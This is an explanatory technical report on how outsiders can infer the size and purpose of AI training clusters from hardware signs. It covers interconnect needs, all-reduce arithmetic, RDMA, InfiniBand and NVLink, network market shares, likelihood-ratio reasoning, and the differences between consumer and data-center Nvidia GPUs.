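# Hardware evidence for the size and purpose of AI training clusters

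## Why training clusters need fast links between chips

A large language model produces its output by combining an input with a very long list of numbers, called parameters, according to fixed rules. Developers set those numbers by training the model on data, and running the finished model for users is called inference. Training the largest models takes far more arithmetic and memory than one chip can supply, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips, which have to exchange results throughout the run. The links between the chips leave traces, as do the chips' electricity supply and cooling. People with no access to a site use those traces to estimate how much AI computing it contains and what its owner uses it for.

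Training clusters are built from accelerators, which are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work in an AI model. Examples include Google's TPU, Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's H100, which developed from graphics chips and is still called a graphics processing unit (GPU). A server that holds accelerators, typically eight, is called a node. APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023) describes an H100 server in which each of the eight GPUs has 80 GB of memory and its own network card.

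A cluster, in the strict sense, is a group of nodes on a network that lets them work on one job. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the handbook to a public database, uses the term more broadly for any large quantity of accelerators on one continuous campus. It reserves "AI supercomputer" for sites where high-bandwidth networking hardware links them. The stricter sense is the useful one for training, because ten thousand accelerators without such a network can be used to answer users' questions, with each node working on its own, but are poorly suited to training one large model.

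Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has, so developers have to divide the work among many chips. APNIC, following a Microsoft paper, puts the memory needed at about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameters, the corrections computed for them and the running records of the optimizer, the program that applies the corrections. At that rate, GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters, would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Training on one chip would also take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that one GPU would need more than three years to train a much smaller model, of 1.3 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

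### One training step

Training is a loop of steps, and each step begins with a batch of text. GPT-3's batch was about 3.2 million tokens, which Avesani and colleagues convert to roughly 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch.

The accelerator first does a forward pass. It runs its tokens through the model's layers in order, predicts the next token at each position, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The results that each layer passes to the next are called activations. The accelerator then does a backward pass, working from the last layer to the first to compute a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The backward pass takes roughly twice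 as long as the forward pass.

Each accelerator now has gradients from only its own share of the text. If each one used only those gradients to update its copy of the model, the copies would drift apart. So the accelerators perform an all-reduce, an operation that adds up all their gradients and gives every accelerator the total. The optimizer then shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Because every copy receives the same update, the copies stay identical and the next step can start.

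The all-reduce is where the network comes in, and the way engineers carry it out decides how much data has to move. The crude method is for each of *p* accelerators to send its whole list of gradients, of size *M*, to all the others. Each then sends (*p* − 1) × *M*, which for a thousand accelerators is 999 times the list. The ring method does far better. The accelerators form a logical ring and cut their lists into *p* chunks. In each round every accelerator passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values before passing the sum along. After *p* − 1 rounds each accelerator has the finished total for one chunk, and another *p* − 1 rounds carry the finished chunks to everyone. Every round moves *M*/*p*, so each accelerator sends

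2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

which comes to just under 2*M* however many accelerators take part. Patarasuk and a colleague or colleagues proved in 2009 that a ring makes optimal use of bandwidth, according to the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020).

A ring runs only as fast as its slowest member. *ATP* (2023), a paper on dividing large models among chips, describes a ring that runs through several servers, where the link between servers sets the speed and the much faster links inside each server are partly wasted. The number of rounds also grows with the number of accelerators, so for small messages engineers often prefer a tree-shaped scheme, which moves the same total amount of data in fewer rounds.

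### Four ways to divide a model

Data parallelism gives each accelerator a copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The accelerators exchange large amounts of gradient data once per update, and this traffic can run between nodes if the scale-out network (the links between nodes or racks) has high bandwidth. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different accelerators, and each accelerator passes activations to the next. This traffic can also run between nodes because it is smaller and only neighbours exchange it, although each accelerator may have to wait for activations to arrive.

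Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several accelerators. They must combine partial results several times per layer, so developers usually keep the group inside one node or rack, where the accelerators are connected by very fast links called the scale-up network. Nvidia's NVLink is the best-known example. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them. Different accelerators hold different experts, so tokens must travel to their experts and back, which requires high bandwidth between all the accelerators in the group. Large training runs combine several of these methods.

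Data parallelism and tensor parallelism place different demands on the links between chips, and the difference is easiest to see on a small model. Avesani and colleagues consider a model the size of GPT-2, with 128 million parameters and 12 layers, on eight GPUs. Data parallelism requires one all-reduce of 256 MB per update. Tensor parallelism requires four all-reduces of about 50 MB in every layer, or 48 for each forward and backward pass through the model, and during the forward pass one is needed every 1.5 milliseconds.

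Now put that second figure against real links. APNIC gives an H100 3,600 Gbit/s in each direction to the other GPUs in its server and 400 Gbit/s through its network card, a ratio of nine to one. A 50 MB ring all-reduce among eight GPUs makes each of them send about 88 MB. Inside the server that takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Through the network cards it would take almost 1.8, longer than the whole interval before the next one. Nor can the developer hide much of the delay, because, as *ATP* points out, the next piece of arithmetic depends on the result. (The 1.5 milliseconds assumes a slower GPU than the H100. A faster one would shorten the interval and make the mismatch worse.)

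### What a slow link costs

Gradient traffic tolerates slower links, but at the scale of current models it is still too heavy for ordinary networks with ordinary training methods. If each eight-GPU node holds one full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU handles an eighth of the parameters, or 8.75 billion. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per gradient, it has 17.5 GB to combine with its counterparts in the other nodes. With many nodes in the ring, it sends about twice that, 35 GB.

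*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a speed of 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB per second, for one port of a recent generation of InfiniBand, a network standard common in AI clusters. At that speed, the all-reduce takes 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7 seconds. At 10 Gbit/s, or 1.25 GB per second, it takes 28 seconds.

How much 28 seconds of communication slows training depends on how long the arithmetic takes. Suppose the arithmetic takes 10 seconds per step, an invented but plausible figure, with two-thirds of that in the backward pass. Accelerators can start sending the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones, so a well-written program overlaps some of the communication with the backward pass. The table shows the share of each step that the GPUs would spend waiting, with no overlap and with as much as the backward pass allows.

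| Link per GPU | Time for the all-reduce | Waiting, nothing hidden | Waiting, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 0.7 s | 7% | about 0% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.8 s | 22% | about 0% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 28 s | 74% | 68% |

The example's most serious omission is memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the full training state of this model takes up 1,120 GB, and a node of eight H100s has only 640 GB. A real developer would spread each copy over more than one node or divide the optimizer's records among nodes, and either choice changes the traffic. The example also assumes that every link runs at its full rated speed, that starting each round takes no time, and that each GPU has its own network port. The last assumption is realistic, since *Symphony* (2026), a paper on ring traffic, describes modern hosts with eight GPUs and eight network cards, on which the software runs several rings in parallel,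 one per port. The assumption of full speed is less safe, because the same paper stresses that a ring fills its links only when all the transfers start and finish together.

A developer can also synchronise less often by processing more text before each update, and some training methods synchronise far less often still to cope with slow links. The 28 seconds is therefore a result of the standard method, not a physical barrier.

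*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful calculation for a cluster closer to the frontier. It models a hypothetical training run for a model of about 100 trillion parameters on 1.67 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, with 14.4 Tbit/s per GPU inside the rack and 800 Gbit/s between racks. At those speeds the GPUs wait for the network during about 5% of each step. Cutting the links inside the rack to 800 Gbit/s raises the share to more than 40%. Cutting the links between racks to 100 Gbit/s raises it to between 55% and 85%, depending on the model's design. That is much worse than the 100 Gbit/s row in the table, in large part because faster chips finish their arithmetic sooner, so less of the traffic can move while they compute. The standard design gained nothing from speeds above 400 Gbit/s between racks.

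Chips training a mixture-of-experts version of the same model spend about 20% of each step waiting, even on the fast network. Each token passes through only 28.4 trillion of the parameters, so training needs about a third as much arithmetic, but the copies of the model still have to synchronise the gradients of every expert. All these figures are calculated assuming ideal network protocols and no congestion, so actual waits would probably be longer.

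### Signs, and how much they are worth

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes high-bandwidth communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and proposes that outsiders could use it to check what a developer is doing. A fast network is one example of a hardware signature, meaning an observable feature of equipment or its operation that is more likely if a site trains AI models than if it does something else.

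How much more likely is the whole question, and the likelihood ratio expresses it as a number. It is the probability of seeing the feature if the site trains models, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site does something else. To use it, a forecaster starts with the odds that seemed right before the observation and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a building trains large models, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that it has a feature found in 90% of training sites and 10% of other data centers. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the new odds are 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. This one observation raises the probability a lot, but there is still almost a one in three chance that the building does something else.

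A feature is a necessary sign of training if every training site has it, and a sufficient sign if no other kind of site does. Real features only approach these ideals, and many are close to necessary but far from sufficient. For example, a fast scale-out network is close to necessary for training a very large model by standard methods, but scientific supercomputers and some sites that run finished models also have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of training sites and 60% of the other sites under consideration have a feature. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.65, which raises a forecaster's probability that a site is used for training from 20% to 29%. Failing to find it, after a search that would have turned it up, has a ratio of 1 to 40, which lowers her probability from 20% to below 1%.

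A forecaster can multiply the ratios together only if the signs are independent of each other, given what the site does. Two independent signs with a ratio of 9 each would take the forecaster from 20% to 95%. But if both signs come from the same purchase, such as a rack sold with fast links and liquid cooling already fitted, the second adds almost nothing to the first, and the estimate should stay near 69%.

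### How many, of what kind, used for what

A forecaster who studies a site wants to know how many accelerators it has, what kind they are, and what they are used for. A count means little without the chip type, so analysts often convert it to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it believes this is now widely used for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training.

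The H100e unit is convenient, but it is based on paper specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Two sites with the same H100e can therefore differ greatly in their ability to train a single model. The omission also matters for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure draws on a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

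Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public database updated in September 2026, shows how unevenly the three questions can be answered. It estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power, the electricity used by computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and what is known about the supply and efficiency of chips. Epoch AI lists four types of TPU at the site. It expects the site to reach 904,000 H100e and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would be about 4.5 times the current computing capacity on about 1.7 times the power. An estimate of the site's future capacity that used the correct power but assumed today's mix of chips would therefore be far too low.

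The entry lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user but marks this "speculative". Even if the user were confirmed, we would not know whether the chips were training a model or serving one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives company-wide estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips.

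## How RDMA, InfiniBand and NVLink work

InfiniBand was the usual scale-out network for large AI clusters for several years, and many people still treat it as a sign of AI training, though the standard predates those clusters by more than a decade. Its main advantage is that it moves data between machines with very little help from their processors, but rival networks now do this too.

### One block of data, three routes

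Suppose a program has to move a 1 MiB block of gradients (about a million bytes) from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another. Each server also has an ordinary processor (CPU) with its own main memory, and a network card. PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a computer, links the GPU, CPU and network card.

The most familiar way to send the block is TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries most internet traffic. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, describe how NCCL, Nvidia's widely used library for all-reduces and similar operations, falls back on TCP/IP when the network card cannot do anything better. The journey then looks like this:

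1. The block crosses PCIe from the GPU into a buffer in main memory that belongs to the program.
2. The program calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, which copies the block into its own memory, cuts it into packets and adds addresses.
3. The network card reads the packets from the kernel's memory and sends them.
4. The receiving card writes them into kernel memory and interrupts the CPU, which has to leave other work to process them.
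5. The kernel copies the data into the receiving program's buffer.
6. The block crosses PCIe again, into the second GPU.

The block has stopped in main memory four times, twice in each server, and both CPUs have worked on it.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards read and write a program's memory without the kernel. The program first registers a buffer, which fixes the buffer's place in physical memory and gives the card a map to it. The sending card then reads the block directly from that buffer, and the receiving card writes it into the buffer at the other end. This removes the kernel's two copies, its packet processing and the interrupts, and the receiving CPU need not take part in the transfer. But the block still passes through main memory once in each server on its way from one GPU to the other.

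GPUDirect RDMA, a feature of Nvidia's data-center and workstation GPUs, removes those two stops as well. The sending card reads the first GPU's memory over PCIe, and the receiving card writes into the second GPU's memory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* says the feature works over both InfiniBand and RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which provides the same kind of memory access over Ethernet equipment.

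| Route | Stops in main memory | Kernel's work on each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | 4 | Two copies, packet processing, calls and interrupts |
| RDMA into main memory | 2 | None |
| GPUDirect RDMA | 0 | None |

Avoiding copies saves the most time. *CoRD* (2023) measured the effect of each shortcut by removing them one at a time, and found that copying added as much as 140 microseconds per MiB. Sending a MiB at 400 Gbit/s takes only about 21 microseconds, so copying it at that rate would take several times as long. Kernel calls added only a small fixed delay. Having the program keep checking for finished transfers, instead of waiting for an interrupt, mattered more than avoiding those calls.

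A database paper, *The End of Slow Networks* (2015), compared TCP/IP with RDMA on the same InfiniBand hardware, which separates the effect of the software from that of the cable. RDMA reached about 6.8 GB per second, and TCP/IP reached 3.5. An 8-byte message took the sending CPU around 450 cycles with RDMA and 13,264 with TCP/IP. That hardware is old, but CPU overhead is still a problem. *FlexiNS* (2025) attributes more than 60% of the CPU's work in conventional networking to copying data.

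According to NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, GPUDirect RDMA works best when only PCIe switches lie between the GPU and the network card. A path through a CPU is slower, and a path from one CPU to another may be extremely slow or unreliable. Engineers therefore have good reason to give each GPU its own network card close by, as in the H100 server that APNIC describes. Eight fast network cards in one server are better evidence than a single card that GPU work is spread over many servers.

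### Queue pairs and the work of the network card

A program gives an RDMA card instructions through a queue pair, which consists of a send queue and a receive queue in memory that the card can read. To send the block, the program adds a work request to the send queue with the block's address, its length and its destination in remote memory. The program then writes to the card's doorbell register, which alerts the card to the new request.

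The card then fetches the request, reads the block, cuts it into packets and sends them. The card at the other end writes the data to the requested address and returns acknowledgements. When the transfer is over, the sending card adds an entry to a completion queue. *High-Speed Query Processing over High-Speed Networks* (2015) points out that the program can check this queue at any time, which makes it easier to compute and communicate at the same time. Training software depends on this to send gradients during the backward pass.

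With GPUDirect RDMA, the data bypass the CPU, but a CPU thread has traditionally still written the work requests. Newer software lets the GPU write these requests itself. In *GPU-Initiated Communication*, Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues (2026) built a minimal version of this method and found that it completed an 8-byte write in 4.0 microseconds. A well-tuned CPU thread came within 0.07 microseconds of that but needed a dedicated CPU core. The GPU method is most useful for mixture-of-experts models, because the GPU computes each token's destination during the calculation and then sends a very large number of small messages.

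In the usual mode, each queue pair connects to exactly one partner, so a program in a large cluster that sends to thousands of others needs thousands of queue pairs. According to *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026), a network card can hold the records of only a few thousand and has to fetch the rest over PCIe. Baydamirli and colleagues found that when every GPU sent to every other, the cards lost 59% of their message rate at about 3,000 active connections. A ring all-reduce largely avoids this problem because each accelerator sends only to its neighbour.

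### Why a lost packet can stall a training job

Ethernet switches drop packets when more arrive than they can hold. RDMA cards commonly recover using go-back-N, in which the sender resends the missing packet and everything it sent after it. This delay barely affects most programs, but it matters in synchronous training because no accelerator can update its copy of the model until it has the total of the gradients from all accelerators. *OptiNIC* (2025) notes that a single lost packet can block an entire collective operation (an all-reduce or a similar operation).

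The risk grows quickly with the number of nodes. Let *q* be the chance that a given node suffers such a delay during one training step. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of *p* nodes holds up the step is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*p*

If *q* is 0.001, a job on one node would lose time in 0.1% of steps, a job on 1,000 nodes in 63%, and a job on 5,000 nodes in more than 99%.

*Reimagining RDMA Through the Lens of ML* (2025) reports that in all-reduces across 128 nodes on a congested network, the slowest 1% took more than five times as long as the median. The delays arose because cards had to resend missing packets and hold back later data until those packets arrived. The paper proposes that nodes stop waiting after a time limit and continue without the late data. This cut the 99th-percentile time by a factor of 2.3 and lost less than 1% of the data, which the paper argues training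 can tolerate.

InfiniBand prevents most packet loss because a sender transmits only when the next device has room for the data. RoCE networks usually imitate this with pause signals, which a switch sends to the device feeding it data when its buffers fill up. The pauses can spread from switch to switch and hold up unrelated traffic, so a RoCE network needs careful tuning to perform like InfiniBand.

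### NVLink and the network inside the rack

Queue pairs and network cards belong to the scale-out network. In the scale-up network inside a node or rack, a GPU can use NVLink to read and write another GPU's memory with the same kind of instructions it uses for its own, without a work request or network card. Hu and colleagues describe NVLink as NCCL's preferred path between GPUs in the same machine, with PCIe as the fallback.

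NVLink's speed has risen twelvefold in five generations:

| NVLink generation | GPU | GB/s per GPU, one way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | V100 | 150 |
| 3 | A100 | 300 |
| 4 | H100 | 450 |
| 5 | Blackwell | 900 |
| 6 | Rubin | 1,800 |

The first three speeds are from ML Engineering's *Networking* (2024), an engineer's online handbook. The last two are half of the 1.8 and 3.6 TB/s that Nvidia advertises, because vendors tend to add the two directions together. The handbook describes a test between A100s that reached only 40% of the advertised 600 GB/s, which looked low because the one-way speed was 300 GB/s. By comparison, the fifth generation of PCIe gives a device about 63 GB/s each way.

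NVLink groups have also grown. For years, most were single servers with eight GPUs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack through NVLink switches, so developers can spread tensor and expert parallelism over nine times as many chips. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-end Switch Sales to Approach $1 Trillion* (2026) reports that NVLink still dominates scale-up networks but forecasts that Ethernet will overtake it there by the end of the decade.

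Scale-out links are much slower than NVLink, and the gap has not narrowed since the H100, which had a 400 Gbit/s card. Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell, usually comes with 800 Gbit/s (100 GB/s) cards, which are still a ninth as fast as its NVLink. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that suppliers were sampling faster switches, with 1,600 Gbit/s ports, in the second quarter of 2026.

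An analyst who knows only that a site has InfiniBand therefore knows little about the network's speed. The generation name indicates the speed of a standard four-lane port, which is 200 Gbit/s for HDR, 400 Gbit/s for NDR and 800 Gbit/s for XDR. ML Engineering also recommends asking for the number of links.

### InfiniBand and its rivals

An industry consortium published the first InfiniBand standard in 2000, and for years many companies made cards and switches for it. By 2019, after the market had consolidated, only the Israeli company Mellanox was still releasing new InfiniBand products. Nvidia agreed that year to buy Mellanox for $6.9 billion and completed the purchase in 2020. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI accelerators, thus became in practice the only supplier of the network that most AI clusters used at the time.

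Buyers had reason to look for an alternative to InfiniBand. At a 2023 conference reported by The Next Platform, the Meta researcher Jongsoo Park described a cluster of 2,000 A100s on RoCE that Meta used to train Llama 2, and put InfiniBand's advantage at about 15% for the same port speed. His colleague Petr Lapukhov said that the most important property of an AI network was whether its parts arrived on time. InfiniBand had only one supplier, while Ethernet had many. InfiniBand's original addressing scheme also limits a network to fewer than 49,000 ports, although operators now get around this with longer addresses.

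Amazon developed its own network card, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). Its protocol guarantees packet delivery but not order, so a message's packets can travel by many paths at once. ML Engineering gives a network bandwidth of 3,200 Gbit/s for an eight-GPU Amazon server with the second version of EFA, equal to that of eight 400 Gbit/s cards.

Google and Huawei extend the scale-up network far beyond one rack. Google's TPUs link directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and optical switches join blocks of the grid into larger ones. A group can have up to 9,216 TPUv7 chips, each with about 600 GB/s in each direction by Google's specifications. Google connects groups over its Ethernet data-center network. Huawei's UnifiedBus joins CPUs and accelerators. In the CloudMatrix 384 system, it links 384 Ascend 910C chips across several racks at roughly 390 GB/s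 per chip in each direction. A separate RoCE network connects these systems to each other.

| Network | What it joins | Main supplier | Users in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | Nodes and racks | Nvidia | Microsoft, SoftBank, many scientific centers |
| RoCE and other Ethernet | Nodes and racks | Many, including Nvidia | Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI |
| EFA | Nodes and racks | Amazon | Amazon and its cloud customers |
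| TPU interconnect | Up to thousands of chips | Google | Google and companies that rent its TPUs |
| UnifiedBus | Hundreds of chips | Huawei | Huawei and its customers in China |

These categories overlap in market statistics because EFA runs over Ethernet switches and Google connects groups of TPUs to one another by Ethernet. Direct access to GPU memory does not prove that a site uses RDMA, since Google's cloud offers GPUDirect-TCPX, which moves data between network cards and GPU memory over TCP.

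Ethernet has quickly overtaken InfiniBand in AI clusters. In late 2023, InfiniBand had more than 80% of the market for networks that join accelerators, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro Group reported by Converge Digest. By 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), which names Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI as adopters. InsideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) names Google as another.

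InfiniBand is still used in AI, however. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) reports that InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while Ethernet kept about two-thirds of the market. Dell'Oro believes that much of the InfiniBand demand came from upgrades to existing sites, which an analyst who counted only newly built clusters could miss.

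A buyer that chooses Ethernet may still be buying from Nvidia. *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia first became the revenue leader in data-center Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026.

### From InfiniBand to AI training

A large AI training cluster doesn't necessarily use InfiniBand. Meta built two clusters of 24,000 GPUs each to train Llama 3, one with RoCE and one with InfiniBand, according to *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026). A search for InfiniBand would have missed the RoCE cluster.

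A cluster that uses InfiniBand is also not necessarily for AI, because InfiniBand was common in scientific computing before the boom in generative AI. The InfiniBand Trade Association (2022) counted it in 197 of the 500 systems on the June 2022 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. By November 2025 the number had risen to 276, or 55%, according to the association's *InfiniBand and RoCE Connect 71% of All TOP500 Supercomputers*. The association exists to promote the technology, but anyone can check its count against the public list.

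Some of that growth is due to AI, so it matters how many of these machines have accelerators. Nvidia says its networking equipment connects 376 systems on the June 2026 list, the vast majority through InfiniBand. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) counts only 277 systems with accelerators of any make. Even if all 277 used Nvidia's network, 99 of the machines on that network would have no accelerators. The true number is higher, because many accelerated systems use other networks. Six of the ten fastest machines, for example, use HPE's Slingshot network, and only two use InfiniBand.

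Individual entries show that InfiniBand can be a misleading sign of AI training. The June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026) includes a machine at Tohoku University in Japan that uses InfiniBand to connect NEC vector processors, which are designed for scientific calculation. It also includes a cluster at the Japanese cloud company Sakura Internet that uses Ethernet to connect Nvidia B200s, among the most capable AI accelerators of their generation. Even InfiniBand together with AI accelerators is not conclusive, because the list shows that combination at the German Climate Computing Center, which mainly does climate simulation.

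Other users are harder to count. Large storage systems use RDMA to serve files to many machines at once, so an InfiniBand order may be for the storage rather than the accelerators. The two database papers from 2015 ran their tests on InfiniBand to get faster queries. Some trading firms have bought InfiniBand for its short delays, but they rarely publish what they own.

How much the sign is worth depends on what else the site could be, and the market figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a forecaster has narrowed a site built in 2025 down to an AI cluster or a scientific supercomputer, and gives the AI cluster a 20% chance. InfiniBand took at most a third of the spending on switches for AI clusters that year, and 55% of TOP500 systems had it. If she treats these shares as probabilities, the likelihood ratio is

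0.33 ÷ 0.55 = 0.6

Finding InfiniBand would then lower her probability of an AI cluster from 20% to 13%. With the older figures (InfiniBand had more than 80% of the AI market in late 2023 and 39% of the TOP500 in mid-2022), the ratio would have been about 2, and the same discovery would have raised her probability to 34%.

These ratios are crude because shares of spending differ from shares of sites, the TOP500 includes some AI clusters and omits machines whose owners never submit them, and Dell'Oro's AI clusters include some that run finished models. These mismatches could partly explain the reversal from 2 to 0.6. A safer conclusion is that InfiniBand now barely distinguishes an AI cluster from a supercomputer. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, thinks plenty of scientific laboratories may still prefer InfiniBand, which supports this conclusion.

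InfiniBand is much stronger evidence when the alternative is an ordinary data center that runs websites and business software. If 1% of such sites had it (an invented figure), the ratio would be about 33, and the forecaster's probability would rise from 20% to 89%. But from InfiniBand alone, she could conclude only that the site does some kind of tightly coupled computing or uses fast storage. She would need to find accelerators before she could say much about AI, and she would need further evidence to distinguish training from inference.

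The absence of InfiniBand is now only weak evidence against an AI cluster. On the 2025 figures, about two-thirds of AI clusters would lack it, compared with 99% of ordinary data centers in the same invented example, so a thorough search that found none would lower her probability only from 20% to about 14%. Finding no fast scale-out network of any kind would be much stronger evidence against large-scale training, since standard methods of training a very large model need one. To establish that, she would have to check the Ethernet equipment too. Almost every data center has Ethernet, so the useful details are the port speed, the number of network cards per accelerator and whether those cards can access the accelerators' memory directly.

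## What data-center chips can do that consumer graphics cards cannot

Whether a network card can access a GPU's memory directly depends partly on the GPU's product line. Nvidia sells GeForce cards for games, RTX PRO cards (formerly Quadro) for professional workstations, and data-center accelerators (formerly Tesla) such as the H100. All of them do the matrix arithmetic that AI needs, and some cheaper products contain the same chip as more expensive ones. An analyst who hears of ten thousand GeForce cards in a warehouse therefore needs to know what those cards can't do and whether their owner could change that.

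Nvidia can leave a feature out of the silicon, in which case the owner cannot add it. It can block the feature in the driver, the software through which programs use the card, though a capable engineer may be able to restore it. It can also forbid a use in the driver's licence, which stops only people who respect the licence or fear the consequences of breaking it.

### Three products of one generation

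The table compares three products from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Most of the GeForce column comes from Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*, and the launch price comes from TechPowerUp. The workstation column comes from Nvidia's comparison of its RTX PRO 6000 cards, except for the price, which is for the previous model and comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Confirms GeForce Cards Lack P2P Support*. Nvidia publishes no list price for the B200, so the table uses the range that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for a Blackwell accelerator in 2024.

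| | GeForce RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | B200 accelerator | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | No | No | 900 GB/s each way | Silicon |
| GPUDirect RDMA | No | Yes | Yes | Probably driver |
| Direct GPU-to-GPU transfer over PCIe | No | Yes | Yes | Driver |
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 180 GB HBM3e | Memory chips fitted; silicon for HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | About 8,000 GB/s | Silicon |
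| Error correction | None listed | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Form | Two-slot card with fans | Two-slot card with fans | Module on a server board | Board |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 600 W | 1,000 W | Chip and board |
| Use in a data center | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Licence |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | $6,800 (previous model) | $30,000 to $40,000 | Nvidia's pricing |

The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same chip, the GB202, on cards of the same size. Nvidia enables 21,760 of the chip's small arithmetic units in the GeForce card and 24,064 in the professional one. NVIDIA rates the professional card at 4,000 trillion AI operations per second, about a fifth more than the GeForce card's 3,352. Both cards read their memory over 512 data lines at 28 Gbit/s each, which gives

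512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s

The B200 is a different chip from the RTX 5090 and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and connect to it over thousands of lines. These connections let the B200 read memory faster than the RTX 5090, which is especially useful for inference. To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to read every parameter of an ordinary model (one without separate experts), so a model that fills 28 GB can produce at most 64 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and about 286 on a B200.

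Memory capacity is the tighter limit for training. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, according to APNIC, so a model of 2 billion parameters would fill the RTX 5090's memory and leave no room for activations. The B200 has room for about 11 billion parameters.

Error correction repairs memory bits that flip by accident, and these errors have many chances to occur in a long training run on thousands of cards. NVIDIA lists error correction for the professional card but not for the RTX 5090. However, GDDR7 chips can also correct some errors internally, so the difference is smaller than it appears in the table.

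Not every GPU that Nvidia sells for data centers resembles the B200. NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) describes a third product built on the GB202, with 96 GB of GDDR7 at 1,597 GB/s. It has no NVLink, and it has no fans because the server's fans push air through it. Nvidia markets it for inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), rendering and scientific computing. An invoice for "data-center GPUs" could therefore refer to chips whose only fast link to each other is PCIe.

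### A block in the driver

Peer-to-peer (P2P) transfer over PCIe lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly, without going through main memory. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, Nvidia's workstation and data-center GPUs support P2P over PCIe, but the GeForce RTX 50 series doesn't.

Consumer GPU hardware can support peer-to-peer (P2P) transfers, even though Nvidia's driver blocks them. *Patching NVIDIA's Driver and vLLM to Enable P2P on Consumer GPUs* (2026) describes a community version of the driver that enables P2P on cards that officially lack it. Every PCIe device has windows, called BARs, through which other devices can address its memory, and the modified driver makes each GPU write directly to the other's memory through them. The guide reports that the hardware handled this without trouble and calls the block "purely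 a product segmentation decision". Outsiders can modify the driver's kernel modules because Nvidia publishes their source code, and according to Nvidia, Blackwell GPUs run only on these open modules.

The patch doesn't necessarily make much difference. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* describes a test of two RTX 5090s sharing an inference task by tensor parallelism. According to NCCL logs, the cards had stopped passing data through main memory, but performance rose by only about 2.7%. The tester timed each setting only once, so even that gain could be noise.

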